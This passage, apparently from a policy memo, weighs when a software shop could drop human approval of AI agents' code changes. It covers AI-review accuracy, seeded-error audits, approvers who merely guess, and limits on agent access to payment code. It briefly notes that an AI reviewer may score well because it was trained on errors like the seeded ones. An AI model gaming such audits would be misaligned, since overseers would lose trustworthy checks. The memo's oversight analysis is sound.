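The shop can end the rule if AI review becomes good enough. If the AI reviewer caught 95% of harmful errors and approvers caught half of the rest, approvers would spend 400 hours of senior time for each critical error they stopped. The shop might get more protection by spending those hours on better tests or faster reversal. It should first confirm the 95% figure with fresh seeded errors and a year of audits, since the AI reviewer's developer may have trained it on errors like those seeded before.

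The rule should also end if approvers can't tell faulty changes from sound ones. An approver who refuses 5% of each is guessing, and her signature gives everyone else a reason to stop checking. Until the shop has a better check, it can release these changes to a few customers at a time or keep agents away from the payment code.

If the shop ends the rule for one kind of change, it can easily reverse that decision while the approvers still work there and their skills are current. It should therefore have them continue their unaided work for at least the first year of audits, and decide in advance what would lead it to restore approval, such as a second double charge within six months.
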